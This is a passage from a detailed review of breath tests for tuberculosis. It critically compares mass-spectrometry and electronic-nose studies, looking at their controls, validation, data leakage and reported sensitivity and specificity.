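The urea and isoniazid tests each measure one gas that the researchers expect. Most other groups have measured everything their instruments could detect in a person's breath, and trained a classifier to find what differs in people with TB.

The results depend heavily on whether the controls were healthy or had symptoms like those of TB.

### People without TB symptoms as controls

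Michael Phillips of the New Jersey company Menssana Research led three of the early studies. For *Volatile biomarkers of pulmonary tuberculosis in the breath* (2007), Phillips, Cataneo and colleagues used GC-MS to analyse the breath of 42 hospital patients with suspected TB and 59 healthy people. Their classifiers separated the two groups perfectly, whether or not the patients' cultures were positive.

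The more useful comparison was between the 23 patients with positive cultures and the 19 with negative ones. A fuzzy logic classifier, which uses degrees of membership in a group instead of yes-or-no rules, made no mistakes on its training data. In leave-one-out testing, it correctly identified 22 of the 23 culture-positive patients but only 15 of the 19 culture-negative patients, a specificity of 79%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for specificity was wide, from 57% to 91%.

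Hospital equipment may account for some of the difference between the patients and the healthy people. *Breath Tests in Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* lists seven compounds whose levels were higher in all the patients, with or without TB. One is the plastics by-product later found in the skin study. Another is 1,3-isobenzofurandione, or phthalic anhydride, which is used to make the softeners in flexible plastics such as medical tubing.

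Five years later, in *Point-of-care breath test for biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis*, Phillips, Basa-Dalay and colleagues (2012) kept the chromatography column but replaced the mass spectrometer with a vibrating crystal, which measures how much material leaves the column but cannot identify it. The instrument cost about a tenth as much as a laboratory GC-MS system, which then cost nearly $200,000, and it finished a test in six minutes. The team tested 130 people with TB and 121 controls in the Philippines, Britain and India. The controls were being screened for TB but had no symptoms, no suspicious X-ray and no known recent exposure.

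To reduce the influence of room air, the researchers calculated a gradient for each part of the chromatogram:

gradient = V(breath) / I(breath) − V(air) / I(air)

V is the signal in the breath or room-air sample, and I is the signal from a calibration standard. The researchers divided the chromatogram into 100 windows and kept the eight that separated patients from controls better than random assignment to the two groups would.

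The test had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 72%. Phillips and colleagues describe this as 80% accuracy, but the 0.80 is an AUC, and the share of people whom the test classified correctly was about 72%. Even that may be too high, because the researchers chose the windows, built the classifier and measured its performance on the same 251 people. The patients should also have been fairly easy to detect. Nearly all of them had a positive sputum smear, so they were coughing up large numbers of bacteria. (They were also older than the controls, but this does not explain the result, since the AUC rose to 0.84 in a subgroup where the ages matched.)

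*Preliminary investigation of human exhaled breath for tuberculosis diagnosis* (Beccaria, Mellors and colleagues, 2018) studied 34 people at a clinic in Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Fourteen had TB confirmed by both a smear and an Xpert test. The other 20 were women with sexually transmitted infections and no symptoms of TB. The team used two-dimensional gas chromatography, which sends whatever leaves the first column through a second, shorter column with a different coating. This separates many compounds that leave the first column together.

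The instrument detected 2,549 features. After removing contaminants, the team used random forests to choose 22 that distinguished the groups. Charts based on these features show the groups well apart, but the researchers chose the features for separating these same 34 people. They did not test the features on anyone else or report a sensitivity or specificity.

### People suspected of TB as controls

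Phillips, Basa-Dalay and colleagues (2010), in *Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested 226 people in the United States, the Philippines and Britain who had symptoms and a high risk of TB. They used GC-MS and subtracted room air in the same way as in 2012. The AUC depended on how they decided who had TB:

| Reference standard | AUC |
|---|---|
| Culture, smear and chest X-ray all positive or all negative | 0.85 |
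| Smear alone | 0.76 |
| Culture alone | 0.68 |
| Chest X-ray alone | 0.66 |
| Clinical suspicion | 0.65 |

The researchers again present their best AUC as an accuracy, here 85%. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, which were 84% and 65%, so it could not have been higher than 84%. The 85% figure also leaves out everyone whose three tests disagreed, including people with a positive culture but a negative smear, who are among those most in need of a new test. When culture alone was the reference, the AUC was 0.68, which is closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect test (1.0).

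In their 2012 paper, Phillips and colleagues note that no reference standard is perfect, and cite estimates of culture's sensitivity as low as 40%. A breath test that correctly detects a case culture missed is counted as wrong, so errors in culture probably lowered the AUC of 0.68 somewhat. But requiring three tests to agree also selects the patients with the most advanced disease, which would raise the AUC even if culture were perfect.

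Kolk, Van Berkel and colleagues (2012), in *Breath analysis as a potential diagnostic tool for tuberculosis*, used GC-MS to analyse breath from people with suspected TB in Cape Town. They trained an SVM on 50 patients with positive sputum cultures and 50 with negative ones, using only seven compounds. The study is still one of the most informative because they then tested the finished classifier on 71 other patients from the same area. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they reported.

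| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| TB patients detected | 36 of 50 (72%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Others cleared | 43 of 50 (86%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| Accuracy | 79% | 77% |

The accuracy hardly changed, partly because the second set had a smaller proportion of TB patients and the classifier was better at recognising people without TB than people with it. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, its accuracy would have risen to 82%. A program that classified everyone as not having TB would have been right for 70% of the second set.

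The fall in sensitivity could be due to chance. If the true sensitivity were 72%, the classifier would detect 13 or fewer of 21 TB patients about one time in five. More importantly, it missed eight of the 21. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in new patients is 41% to 79%, so it is very unlikely to match Xpert Ultra, which detects nine TB patients in ten.

Seven features are far too few for an SVM to fit every possible labelling of 100 samples, so the training score was less inflated than it would have been with the Botswana study's 1,867 features. It could still have been somewhat inflated, because the team chose the seven compounds from many.

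Smear microscopy detected 72% of the culture-positive patients. The breath classifier did no better, even on the patients it was trained on. It did detect some patients whom microscopy missed, so the two tests together might find more cases than either alone. *Breath-based biomarkers for tuberculosis* (Kolk, Van Berkel and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the seven compounds were more likely to come from the patient's response to the infection than from the bacterium.

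Beccaria, Bobak and colleagues (2019), in *Exhaled human breath analysis in active pulmonary tuberculosis diagnostics*, recruited 50 people with suspected TB in Johannesburg. Xpert found TB in 32. The other 18 had symptoms but tested negative, and the team used culture to confirm this in the four who had HIV. They again used a two-dimensional chromatograph. After removing contaminants, the researchers discarded every feature that appeared in at least half of the room-air samples, which cut 1,023 features to 251. Dropping the rarer features left 128.

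They then trained three classifiers on 30 people and tested them on the other 20:

| Classifier | Training sensitivity and specificity | Test sensitivity | Test specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82% and 92% | 15 of 15 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Linear SVM | 100% and 100% | 13 of 15 (87%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Partial least squares | 94% and 84% | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Only five people in the test set did not have TB. A specificity of three out of five has a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 88%, and the SVM's apparent advantage in specificity is a difference of one person. The researchers chose the random forest as the best classifier after seeing these test results. They suggest that its high sensitivity might suit a test for ruling TB out. However, a program that diagnosed TB in everyone would also have detected all 15 TB patients, and would have been right for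 75% of the test set.

The other difficulty is that 21 of the 32 TB patients had HIV, compared with only four of the 18 controls. Diagnosing TB in everyone with HIV would have had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 78%, without any breath test. Beccaria and colleagues argue that HIV did not explain their result, because the random forest correctly classified 75% of the TB patients without HIV. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were only 11 such patients.

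### Children with chest infections

Children have the most to gain from a test that needs no sputum. Xpert MTB/RIF detects only about 62% of confirmed cases in children, and about half of children treated for TB never get a positive laboratory result.

In *Breath can discriminate tuberculosis from other lower respiratory illness in children*, Bobak, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied 31 children, with an average age of six, who were in hospital in Cape Town. Ten had TB confirmed by culture or Xpert. Ten had another chest infection and recovered without TB treatment. The remaining 11 had negative laboratory tests, but doctors diagnosed TB from their symptoms and X-rays, and the children improved on TB drugs.

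The team chose compounds using an algorithm called Boruta. It makes a shuffled copy of each feature, trains a random forest on the real and shuffled features together, and keeps the real features that are repeatedly more useful than the best of the copies. The four that passed were decane, 4-methyloctane and two compounds that the team could not fully identify. In cross-validation, a random forest using these compounds correctly classified eight of the ten children with confirmed TB and all ten with other infections.

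Bobak and colleagues compared their model, which had an AUC of 0.99, with one that used four compounds picked at random, which had an AUC of 0.60. This comparison is too easy because the random compounds didn't go through the selection step. The researchers appear to have run Boruta on all 20 children before splitting them for cross-validation, which is a form of data leakage. A fairer test would shuffle the labels repeatedly and rerun Boruta each time. They describe the final model as almost certainly overfitted.

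The 11 unconfirmed cases are better evidence because the classifier was not trained on them. It classified nine as TB. Xpert detects TB in only 4% to 15% of children like these, so a breath test that worked would be an advance. However, these children's TB diagnoses are less certain, and the classifier was not tested for false alarms on a new group of children without TB.

Another possible explanation is that the four compounds are signs of latent infection as well as of active disease. Among the children who had a skin test, six of eight with confirmed TB and eight of nine with unconfirmed TB tested positive for TB infection, but none of the ten controls did. The study included no children with both a latent infection and pneumonia, who would have been the hardest to classify. The sputum study in the previous section was better in this respect because most of its controls had latent TB.

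### Mass spectrometry without a column

In direct mass spectrometry, breath goes from the bag through a narrow tube into the instrument, which measures all the compounds together for one minute. This skips the column, where compounds spend most of a GC-MS run. Three hospital studies in China have used a version called high-pressure photon ionisation time-of-flight mass spectrometry, in which the whole test takes about five minutes.

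Without a column to separate compounds, fragments from hundreds of them would overlap, so the instrument has to keep most molecules whole. The Chinese instrument uses an ultraviolet lamp instead of the 70-electronvolt beam used in GC-MS. The lamp's photons carry 10.6 electronvolts, which is enough to remove an electron from most VOCs but usually not enough to break them apart. Removing an electron from nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide or water takes more energy, so these main ingredients of breath add little to the spectrum.

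An electric field then accelerates the charged molecules towards a detector. A molecule with mass m and charge q that passes through a voltage V gains the energy qV = ½mv², where v is its speed. The time it takes to cover a distance L is therefore

t = L / v = L × √(m / 2qV)

A molecule four times as heavy takes twice as long, and the instrument calculates the mass from the arrival time.

The drawback of this faster method is that compounds of the same mass are hard to tell apart. All three forms of cymene have a mass of 134 and would produce one signal. Pentane and 2-butanone both have a mass of about 72 and would be recorded as the same feature in these studies, although pentane is a sign of damaged fats and 2-butanone is a common solvent.

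The largest of the three studies was done in Shenzhen and published in 2023. The researchers recruited 518 patients with TB confirmed by Xpert or culture, 810 healthy people with clear chest scans and 77 people with other lung diseases. They trained several classifiers on 70% of the participants and held back 430 people for a blinded test. A random forest detected 144 of the 157 TB patients in the test set, a sensitivity of 92%, and had a specificity of 93%. The researchers found no significant effect of TB treatment.

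Healthy people made up 248 of the 273 controls in that test set, so the specificity mostly reflects them. Among the 25 controls with other lung diseases, specificity was 88% (22 people), with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 96%. XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the last, had done better in validation, but the researchers reported the random forest because it did better in the final test. In a test set this large, that choice probably raised the accuracy by less than a percentage point.

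The researchers tentatively identified the most useful signals, by mass, as isoprene, acetone and 2-butanone. Isoprene and acetone probably fall outside the 10-to-30-minute window that Physics World reported for the Botswana study. The two results don't support each other, but they don't conflict either, since different instruments detect different molecules best. Acetone also rises when a person eats little and the body burns fat, so the Shenzhen classifier may partly detect loss of appetite, which is common in TB and many other illnesses.

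Su, Feng and colleagues (2023) recruited 93 TB patients, 93 people with other lung diseases and 181 healthy people at Guangzhou Chest Hospital for *Detection of mycobacterial pulmonary diseases via breath analysis in clinical practice*. They also recruited 68 people with lung disease caused by non-tuberculous mycobacteria, relatives of the TB bacterium that live in soil and water. This disease can look the same as TB on an X-ray and under a microscope, but it needs different drugs.

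In a blinded test, the classifier for TB had a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 86%, well below the Shenzhen figures. Two likely reasons are that the controls were harder and that Su and colleagues had far fewer TB patients to train on. A separate classifier distinguished TB from the other mycobacterial disease with 84% accuracy. It was correct for 85% of the TB patients and 82% of the others, which is consistent with groups of 34 and 22. This is the best evidence so far that breath can distinguish TB from a closely related infection, although nobody has repeated the study at a second hospital.

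Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breathomics for diagnosing tuberculosis in diabetes mellitus patients*, returned to the Shenzhen hospital. Diabetes raises the risk of TB and also changes the breath, so a classifier trained on other people might fail in this group. The team studied 190 people, comparing those with both diseases to those with only diabetes. XGBoost made no errors on the training set and had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 100% on the test set.

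The paper's text lists 97 people with both diseases and 93 with diabetes alone, but its table reverses these numbers. The reported test accuracy is 90.2%, but the stated sensitivity and specificity imply about 94% for the 28 TB patients and 29 controls in the table. The SVM, the best classifier in Botswana, was the worst here, with an AUC of 0.80.

A single signal, at mass 106, separated the groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. It was lower in the TB patients, and a further 20 people from each group showed the same pattern. In the 2023 study, no single signal had an AUC above 0.75, and mass 106 did not differ between TB patients and controls. Xu and colleagues suggest that the signal may therefore be specific to TB in people with diabetes.

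A difference in surroundings or sample handling seems more likely. Xylene, a solvent found in paint and petrol, has a mass of 106, and people exhale it for some time after breathing it in. The team collected all the samples in the same environment, but the two groups of patients may have spent the preceding hours or days in different parts of the hospital. Measuring the air in those places would be a quick way to check this. GC-MS could also identify the compound.

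### Molecules carried in breath droplets

In *Non-volatile organic compounds in exhaled breath particles correspond to active tuberculosis*, Chen, Bryden and colleagues (2022) analysed the tiny droplets in breath instead of the gas. Droplets carry fats and other molecules too heavy to evaporate, so solvents, perfume and traffic fumes should interfere less. These molecules cannot pass through a gas column, so the team dissolved them, separated them in a liquid and analysed them with a mass spectrometer.

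The participants were 26 South Africans with TB and 73 healthy people, none of whom had HIV, with Xpert as the reference standard. Many gave samples at more than one visit, and the researchers looked for molecules that differed between the groups at all three visits. They found 22, nine of them fats. Together the 22 molecules gave an AUC of 0.97, but the researchers measured this on the same samples they had used to choose the molecules.

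Chen and colleagues write that sex was not significantly related to TB status, but 27% of their TB patients were women, compared with 64% of the healthy group. A difference this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 studies. Some of the 22 molecules could therefore indicate sex rather than TB. Chen and colleagues also call the most useful fat a phosphatidylinositol in the abstract but a phosphatidylserine in the results section, so its identity is unclear.

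One of the 22, N-acetylmuramic acid, is a building block of bacterial cell walls that human cells do not make. Bacteria in everyone's mouth also contain it, so it would be a promising marker only if it came from the lungs.

### Agreement between the lists of compounds

Six of the eight compounds that the Botswana group proposed in 2025 had appeared in earlier studies of TB patients' breath. The 2012 paper by Phillips and colleagues lists four of them as markers from earlier work, and the other two are among the four compounds found in the Cape Town children.

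| Compound | Earlier breath study | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Tridecane | Phillips and colleagues | Some Botswana controls exhaled it |
| 4-Methyldodecane | Phillips and colleagues | Hard to distinguish from similar alkanes |
| L-β-pinene | Phillips and colleagues | Common in plant oils and scented cleaners |
| 2-Butyl-1-octanol | Phillips and colleagues; Beccaria and colleagues in Haiti | Half of the Haitian controls exhaled it |
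| Decane | Bobak and colleagues | Also linked to asthma and lung cancer |
| 4-Methyloctane | Bobak and colleagues | Also linked to asthma and lung cancer |

This is better agreement than the culture studies showed. It also confirms that L-β-pinene was already a known candidate, which the Botswana group's list had left in doubt. But a team with 1,397 features to search will probably find some compounds that others have named, especially if it looks for them. The names are also less certain than they appear. In Johannesburg, Beccaria and colleagues declined to name most of their hydrocarbons because the spectra are so similar. Bobak and colleagues, however, checked decane and 4-methyloctane against the pure substances.

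Phillips and colleagues compared their 2012 results with older lists and reported that four of their eight windows matched known markers. With their crystal detector, they could match compounds only by retention time, on a scale where a straight-chain alkane scores 100 times its number of carbon atoms. The window that includes tridecane, which scores 1,300, runs from 1,243 to 1,313. It also includes 1-methylnaphthalene, 2-butyl-1-octanol and 4-methyldodecane, as well as many compounds unrelated to TB.

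Other comparisons show less overlap. Of the eight compounds the team named in Haiti, only 2-butyl-1-octanol had appeared in an earlier TB breath study. Twelve of the 14 TB patients exhaled it, but so did ten of the 20 controls. The same American laboratory took part in the Haitian study and the Cape Town study of children, but the four compounds it found in the children included none of the eight from Haiti. Differences in age and in the controls could each explain part of this.

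Studies also disagree about whether TB raises or lowers the level of hydrocarbons in breath. In 2010, Phillips and colleagues interpreted alkanes as products of damaged fats, which would make alkanes more abundant in patients. In Haiti, all but one of the selected hydrocarbons were more abundant in the controls. Phillips and colleagues have suggested that the bacteria may consume some compounds. Both processes may occur, but if TB can either raise or lower the level of a hydrocarbon, these explanations give little help in identifying real markers.

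Beccaria and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in sampling, instruments, statistics, patients and controls. Small samples probably contribute too, since even the sputum study's list changed from round to round. The varying lists make it hard to decide which compounds a cheap sensor should detect, although a classifier could still be accurate.

### Ill controls and new patients

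The table puts the main results side by side. It leaves out the Haitian and droplet studies, which reported no sensitivity or specificity.

| Study | Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 2023 | Healthy | 92% | 94% | People held back |
| Shenzhen, 2023 | Other lung disease | 92% | 88% | People held back |
| Xu and colleagues | Diabetes | 89% | 100% | People held back |
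| Phillips and colleagues, 2012 | No TB symptoms | 71% | 72% | Same people |
| Su and colleagues | Healthy and ill | 74% | 86% | People held back |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2007 | Suspected TB | 96% | 79% | Leave-one-out |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2010 | Suspected TB, clear cases only | 84% | 65% | Random comparison |
| Kolk and colleagues | Suspected TB | 62% | 84% | New patients |
| Beccaria and colleagues, Johannesburg | Suspected TB | 100% | 60% | 20 people held back |
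| Bobak and colleagues | Other chest infections | 80% | 100% | Cross-validation |

Tests generally performed worse in studies with ill controls, but there are exceptions. The 2012 test performed poorly even though its controls had no symptoms, perhaps because it used a simpler detector. The test studied in children performed well with ill controls, but that study had only 20 children and probably some data leakage.

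Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because the instrument and the patients stay the same. In Shenzhen, specificity was 94% in healthy people and 88% in people with other lung diseases. This fits the idea that ill controls are harder to classify, but there were 25 of them, so the gap could be due to chance. In Phillips's 2007 study, specificity fell from 100% against healthy people to 79% against other hospital patients, which may be partly because the second comparison was tested more strictly.

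The 93% accuracy the Botswana group reported in 2026 is close to the Shenzhen result, and both studies relied mainly on healthy controls. The Cape Town and Guangzhou results are a better guide to how well such a classifier might work among people with a cough.

The effect of new patients is also hard to measure, because the new people in these TB studies came from the same hospital or area as the training group. External validation in another place is a stricter test, because other populations differ in diet, air and common illnesses, and another team will collect and store the samples a little differently. No mass spectrometry study of TB from 2025 or 2026 appears to have passed this test. The January 2026 review by Adão‐Araújo and colleagues also found that only six studies included people with HIV, two focused on children, and six restricted food or smoking before the breath test.

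A breath classifier can perform much worse at a site other than the one where it was developed. In *Exhaled-Breath Volatile Fingerprints Detect Early-Stage COPD and Stratify Disease Severity*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues used another form of direct mass spectrometry to detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They developed eight classifiers with 660 people at one campus of a Chinese hospital and tested them on 165 people at another campus. The AUC of XGBoost, the best classifier at the first campus, fell from 0.996 to 0.819, and its sensitivity fell from 97% to 58%. The SVM ranked sixth at the first campus but first at the second, with an AUC of 0.865. The classifier that performs best in a single-hospital study may therefore not perform best elsewhere.

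A breast cancer study used the same type of instrument as the Chinese TB studies and tested its classifier at three hospitals, on 249 patients and 1,545 controls. The review *Volatile organic compounds in exhaled breath* reports an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.96 in the original group. Accuracy was 92%, but sensitivity was only 60%. The classifier still ranked most patients above most controls, but its cut-off was too high for the new hospitals, so it missed many cancers. Accuracy was still high because controls far outnumbered patients and most controls were classified correctly. A TB classifier could fail in the same way, so its developers would need to fix the cut-off in advance and report sensitivity and specificity separately at each new site.

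## Electronic noses and other sensors tested in clinics

Most breath devices that researchers have tested in TB clinics are electronic noses, because these need no column, vacuum pump or gas cylinder. The most studied of these for TB is the Aeonose, a hand-held, battery-powered device from The eNose Company in the Netherlands.

### How sensors turn breath into numbers

The Aeonose has three metal-oxide sensors, each a thin film of a material such as tin oxide on a tiny heater. Oxygen from the air sticks to the hot film and binds some of its electrons, which lowers the film's conductivity. Volatile compounds react with that oxygen and free the electrons, so the conductivity rises again. Different compounds react best at different temperatures, so the heater cycles through 32 steps between 260 °C and 340 °C. A single film gives a different reading at each step, much as a row of different sensors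 would.

In *Sensitivity and specificity of an electronic nose in diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis* (Saktiawati, Stienstra and colleagues, 2019), each participant wore a nose clip and breathed through the device for five minutes, with a carbon filter to clean the air they inhaled. The sensors then needed ten minutes to recover, so one device could test about four people an hour.

Each test produces thousands of numbers. In *The accuracy of an electronic nose to diagnose tuberculosis*, Coronel Teixeira, Gómez and colleagues (2023) recorded 36 cycles of 64 readings from every sensor, or 6,912 readings for a three-sensor device. The company's software compressed these to ten features per person. A neural network, a classifier built from layers of weighted sums, then used these features to classify each person as having TB or not.

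Other electronic noses weigh the compounds. Ketchanji Mougang, Endale Mangamba and colleagues (2023), in *On-Field Test of Tuberculosis Diagnosis through Exhaled Breath Analysis*, used eleven vibrating quartz crystals, an extended version of the device with which Zetola and colleagues had followed patients through treatment. The crystals' coatings are ring-shaped molecules like the one that holds iron in haemoglobin. Most contain a different metal, so each coating holds some compounds better than others. A crystal's frequency changes in proportion to the mass that sticks to it:

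Δf = −k × f₀² × Δm / A

Here f₀ is the crystal's normal frequency, Δm is the added mass, A is the area and k is a constant for quartz. These crystals vibrate 20 million times a second, and each added nanogram per square centimetre slows them by about 0.9 vibrations a second, which simple electronics can detect.

Two principal components accounted for more than 95% of the variance in this array's readings, so its eleven sensors did not give eleven independent measurements. All eleven responded more strongly to the breath of TB patients than to that of healthy people, but a larger amount of almost any vapour could cause such a general rise.

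Electronic noses can be cheap because factories make metal-oxide sensors in batches on wafers, like computer chips, and the rest is a pump, a battery and some electronics. But because the design is so simple, nobody can remove a contaminant's signal afterwards, as a chemist can by deleting a peak from GC-MS data. Two teams using different sensors also cannot check whether they have detected the same compounds. As Saktiawati and colleagues explain, the device can recognise only patterns it learned in training, so its makers have to train it on every common lung disease, not just TB.

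### Drift, moisture and differences between devices

Metal-oxide sensors lose reactive sites as they age, so their signal slowly weakens. Suppose a new sensor reads 100 on average for TB patients and 80 for healthy people, and the classifier's cut-off is 90. If the sensor loses 15% of its response, the averages fall to 85 and 68. The device would then miss most patients, although the two groups would still be nearly as far apart.

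To correct for ageing, Saktiawati and colleagues standardised the readings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This works only if the mix of people stays the same. If half of the people in the example have TB, the mean is 90 and the average patient is 10 above it. In a hospital where 85% have TB, the mean is 97 and the average patient is only 3 above it, which would put many more patients below the cut-off.

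Drift can also make a study's results look more accurate than they are. If a team measures its patients in March and its controls in June, a classifier can separate the groups by the age of the sensor instead of by signs of disease. Ketchanji Mougang and colleagues avoided this by testing patients and controls in random order.

Moisture is a problem because exhaled air is about 5% water vapour, or 50 million parts per billion, while most VOCs are present at a few parts per billion or less. Metal oxides and many crystal coatings respond to water too, so a slight change in humidity can affect a reading more than the VOCs do. As a bag of breath cools, water also condenses on its walls and dissolves some of the VOCs. These effects usually just add noise, which makes a classifier less accurate. But if patients gave their samples in a warmer room or a wetter season than the controls, the classifier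 could learn to tell the groups apart by humidity. The Cameroon team monitored humidity and flushed the crystals with dried air between samples. However, each reading was the difference between breath and dried air, so it still included the response to the water in the breath.

Individual devices differ as well. According to Coronel Teixeira and colleagues, even sensors from the same wafer vary slightly in thickness and ageing. Without correction, the heaters of supposedly identical sensors can also differ by as much as 50 °C, and a difference of only 15 °C can change the readings far more than the other variations between sensors do. Because of these differences, a classifier trained on one device may give false positives on another. The eNose Company therefore controls the heater temperature closely. The Paraguayan team used one device throughout its study, which avoided the problem but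 left untested whether the classifier would work on another.

*Classic and New Diagnostic Approaches to Childhood Tuberculosis*, a review, describes an older electronic nose that detected 89% of culture-positive patients from sputum, with a specificity of 91%. In later work, a device called Rob had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 75%, and one called Walter had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 67%.

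### Studies with healthy controls

Ketchanji Mougang and colleagues compared 46 TB patients with 38 healthy people at Laquintinie Hospital in Douala, Cameroon. A molecular sputum test called TB-LAMP had confirmed the patients' TB, and none of them had started treatment. The classifier had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

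The team measured each bag of breath three times and treated the readings as independent when splitting the data. About 91% of test readings therefore had another reading of the same bag in the training set. This data leakage probably had a limited effect on the results, because a linear classifier with eleven features has little capacity to memorise readings from 84 people.

Body weight is a bigger concern, because being underweight can itself change the breath. The average body mass index (BMI) was 19.5 in the patients and 26.3 in the controls. If BMI followed a bell curve in both groups, diagnosing TB in everyone with a BMI below 22.5 would have had a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 83%. The electronic nose did only slightly better than this BMI cutoff would have done.

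The researchers also tested the finished classifier on 16 people who had symptoms but a negative TB-LAMP result. It detected five of the six people whom doctors later diagnosed with TB, and classified eight of the other ten as not having TB. These results are encouraging, especially as the six were not particularly thin, but the 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%.

An early study in Dhaka, Bangladesh, tested a 12-sensor prototype from The eNose Company. A pilot compared 15 people who had severe TB with 15 healthy employees of a research institute, and found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98.5%. The main study recruited 148 patients arriving at a chest clinic, 34 of whom had TB confirmed by culture, and 46 healthy neighbours and employees. The prototype distinguished the TB patients from the healthy people with a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity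 of 85.3%. Sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 74.8% when the TB patients were compared with the clinic's other patients.

When the Dhaka team put everyone without TB into one group, the results were 50% and 60%. The team then removed eleven people who had negative cultures but had repeatedly tested positive on breath, and the results rose to 76.5% and 87.2%, the figures Saktiawati and colleagues quote. The team argued that culture might have missed TB in these eleven. That is plausible for some of them, but nobody followed them up, and removing a test's false positives always improves its specificity.

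A 2017 study in Paraguay used the Aeonose to distinguish TB patients from healthy people and people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Saktiawati and colleagues give its sensitivity as 88% and its specificity as 92%, while Coronel Teixeira and colleagues, from the group that did the study, give 91% and 93%. TB patients are easier to distinguish from people with stable asthma than from people with pneumonia.

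### Studies of people with symptoms

Saktiawati and colleagues recruited 360 consecutive patients with suspected TB at lung clinics and a hospital in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, along with 40 healthy people. They diagnosed TB by combining symptoms, smears, culture, X-rays and at least 18 months of follow-up. After exclusions, 327 people remained. The team trained the Aeonose's classifier on 85 people whose results all indicated TB, apart from some smears, 57 patients whose tests were all negative, and the 40 healthy people. In cross-validation, it detected 72 of the 85 TB cases. It correctly ruled out TB in 27 of the 40 healthy people (68%) but in only 26 of the 57 patients who had tested negative (46%).

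In the published validation, the device had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 42% in 287 patients, but 142 of them were also in the training group. The other 145 had conflicting test results, and the team had kept their diagnoses hidden. Among these 145, the device was positive for 28 of the 43 who probably had TB (65%) and 61 of the 102 who probably did not (60%), so it could barely tell the two groups apart. These patients were the hardest to diagnose by any method, and some of their diagnoses may be wrong, but they are also the patients for whom a clinic would most want another test.

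The test worked better in women, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.76 in men, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They also excluded people with a history of TB, because several who no longer had the disease had breath resembling that of people with active TB. Clinics in areas where TB is common see many former patients, so a device that gives them false positives would be hard to use.

Coronel Teixeira and colleagues tested the Aeonose at Paraguay's national referral hospital for lung disease, on 107 people with symptoms, of whom 91 had TB. Culture confirmed 67 of these cases, and other tests or recovery on TB drugs supported the rest. The researchers added 31 of the participants to the data from 2017 and let the company retrain its network, which reached a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%. The company then classified the other 76 without knowing their diagnoses. It detected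 TB in 34 of the 65 who had it (52%) and correctly ruled it out in four of the 11 who didn't (36%), so it misclassified half of the 76.

All seven people with false positives had pneumonia, and the 2017 data had included no pneumonia patients. Antibiotics were another likely cause of error. Of the people the device misclassified, 82% were taking antibiotics other than TB drugs, compared with 61% of those it classified correctly. After adjustment for age, people on antibiotics had about three times the odds of a wrong result. Doctors often try antibiotics before they test for TB, so many patients would already be taking them when they arrived for a breath test.

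The Paraguayan researchers suggest using the device to rule out TB in simpler settings, and cite their study in an indigenous community. That study found no active TB, so it could show that the device gives few false alarms, but not that it detects the disease.

Bijker, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Exhaled breath analysis*, tested a hand-held electronic nose on 118 Kenyan children under five with symptoms of TB. The AUC was 0.73. At the chosen cut-off, sensitivity was 86% (confidence interval 62% to 96%) and specificity was 42%. These figures come from comparing children with laboratory-confirmed TB to children who were unlikely to have it. They exclude children treated for TB without laboratory confirmation, and such cases are common at this age.

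One study of people with symptoms had much better results. *Volatile Organic Compound Identification-Based Tuberculosis Screening among TB Suspects* (Badola, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested a breath analyser on 334 consecutive patients at a medical college in Dehradun, India, using TrueNat, a molecular sputum test, as the reference standard. The analyser detected 133 of the 139 people with a positive TrueNat result (96%) and gave a negative result for 178 of the 195 who tested negative on TrueNat (91%).

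Their device, the TSI-3000(I) from the Canadian company Technoscan, is an ion mobility spectrometer and not a sensor array. The patient breathes out hard seven to ten times onto a coated card, and the device heats the card to release the compounds. It gives them an electric charge and pulls them through a gas with an electric field. Small, compact molecules bump into the gas less often and arrive sooner:

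t = L / (K × E)

where L is the distance, E is the strength of the field and K is the mobility of the molecule. This separates the compounds partly, so the classifier has more to work with than it would have from three sensors.

The better technology may explain some of the difference, but the study also left out patients who are harder to diagnose. Badola and colleagues excluded people with a history of TB and people whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms without finding the bacterium. By their figures, TrueNat misses 15% of cases, so the second exclusion could matter a good deal. They do not report whose breath the classifier was trained on, or whether the staff who ran the breath test knew the TrueNat results. They also write that they used ethanol and isopropanol to prevent interference from the surroundings. The Indonesian paper names both as contaminants that a filter has to keep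 out, so this is probably an error in the text, but if they did use them near the device, it could have affected the results.

### Whether recruitment explains the results

A device that gave positive results to a random 60% of people would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 40%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% for any device that guesses at random and to 200% for a perfect one, so their sum is a fair way to compare studies that used different cut-offs.

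| Study | People without TB | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, 2017 | Healthy, asthma or COPD | 88% | 92% | 180 |
| Bangladesh | Healthy | 94% | 85% | 179 |
| Cameroon | Healthy | 91% | 86% | 177 |
| Indonesia, training group | Healthy | 85% | 68% | 153 |
| Bangladesh | Other clinic patients | 77% | 75% | 152 |
| Indonesia, training group | Other clinic patients | 85% | 46% | 131 |
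| Kenya | Children with symptoms | 86% | 42% | 128 |
| Indonesia, hidden diagnoses | Other clinic patients | 65% | 40% | 105 |
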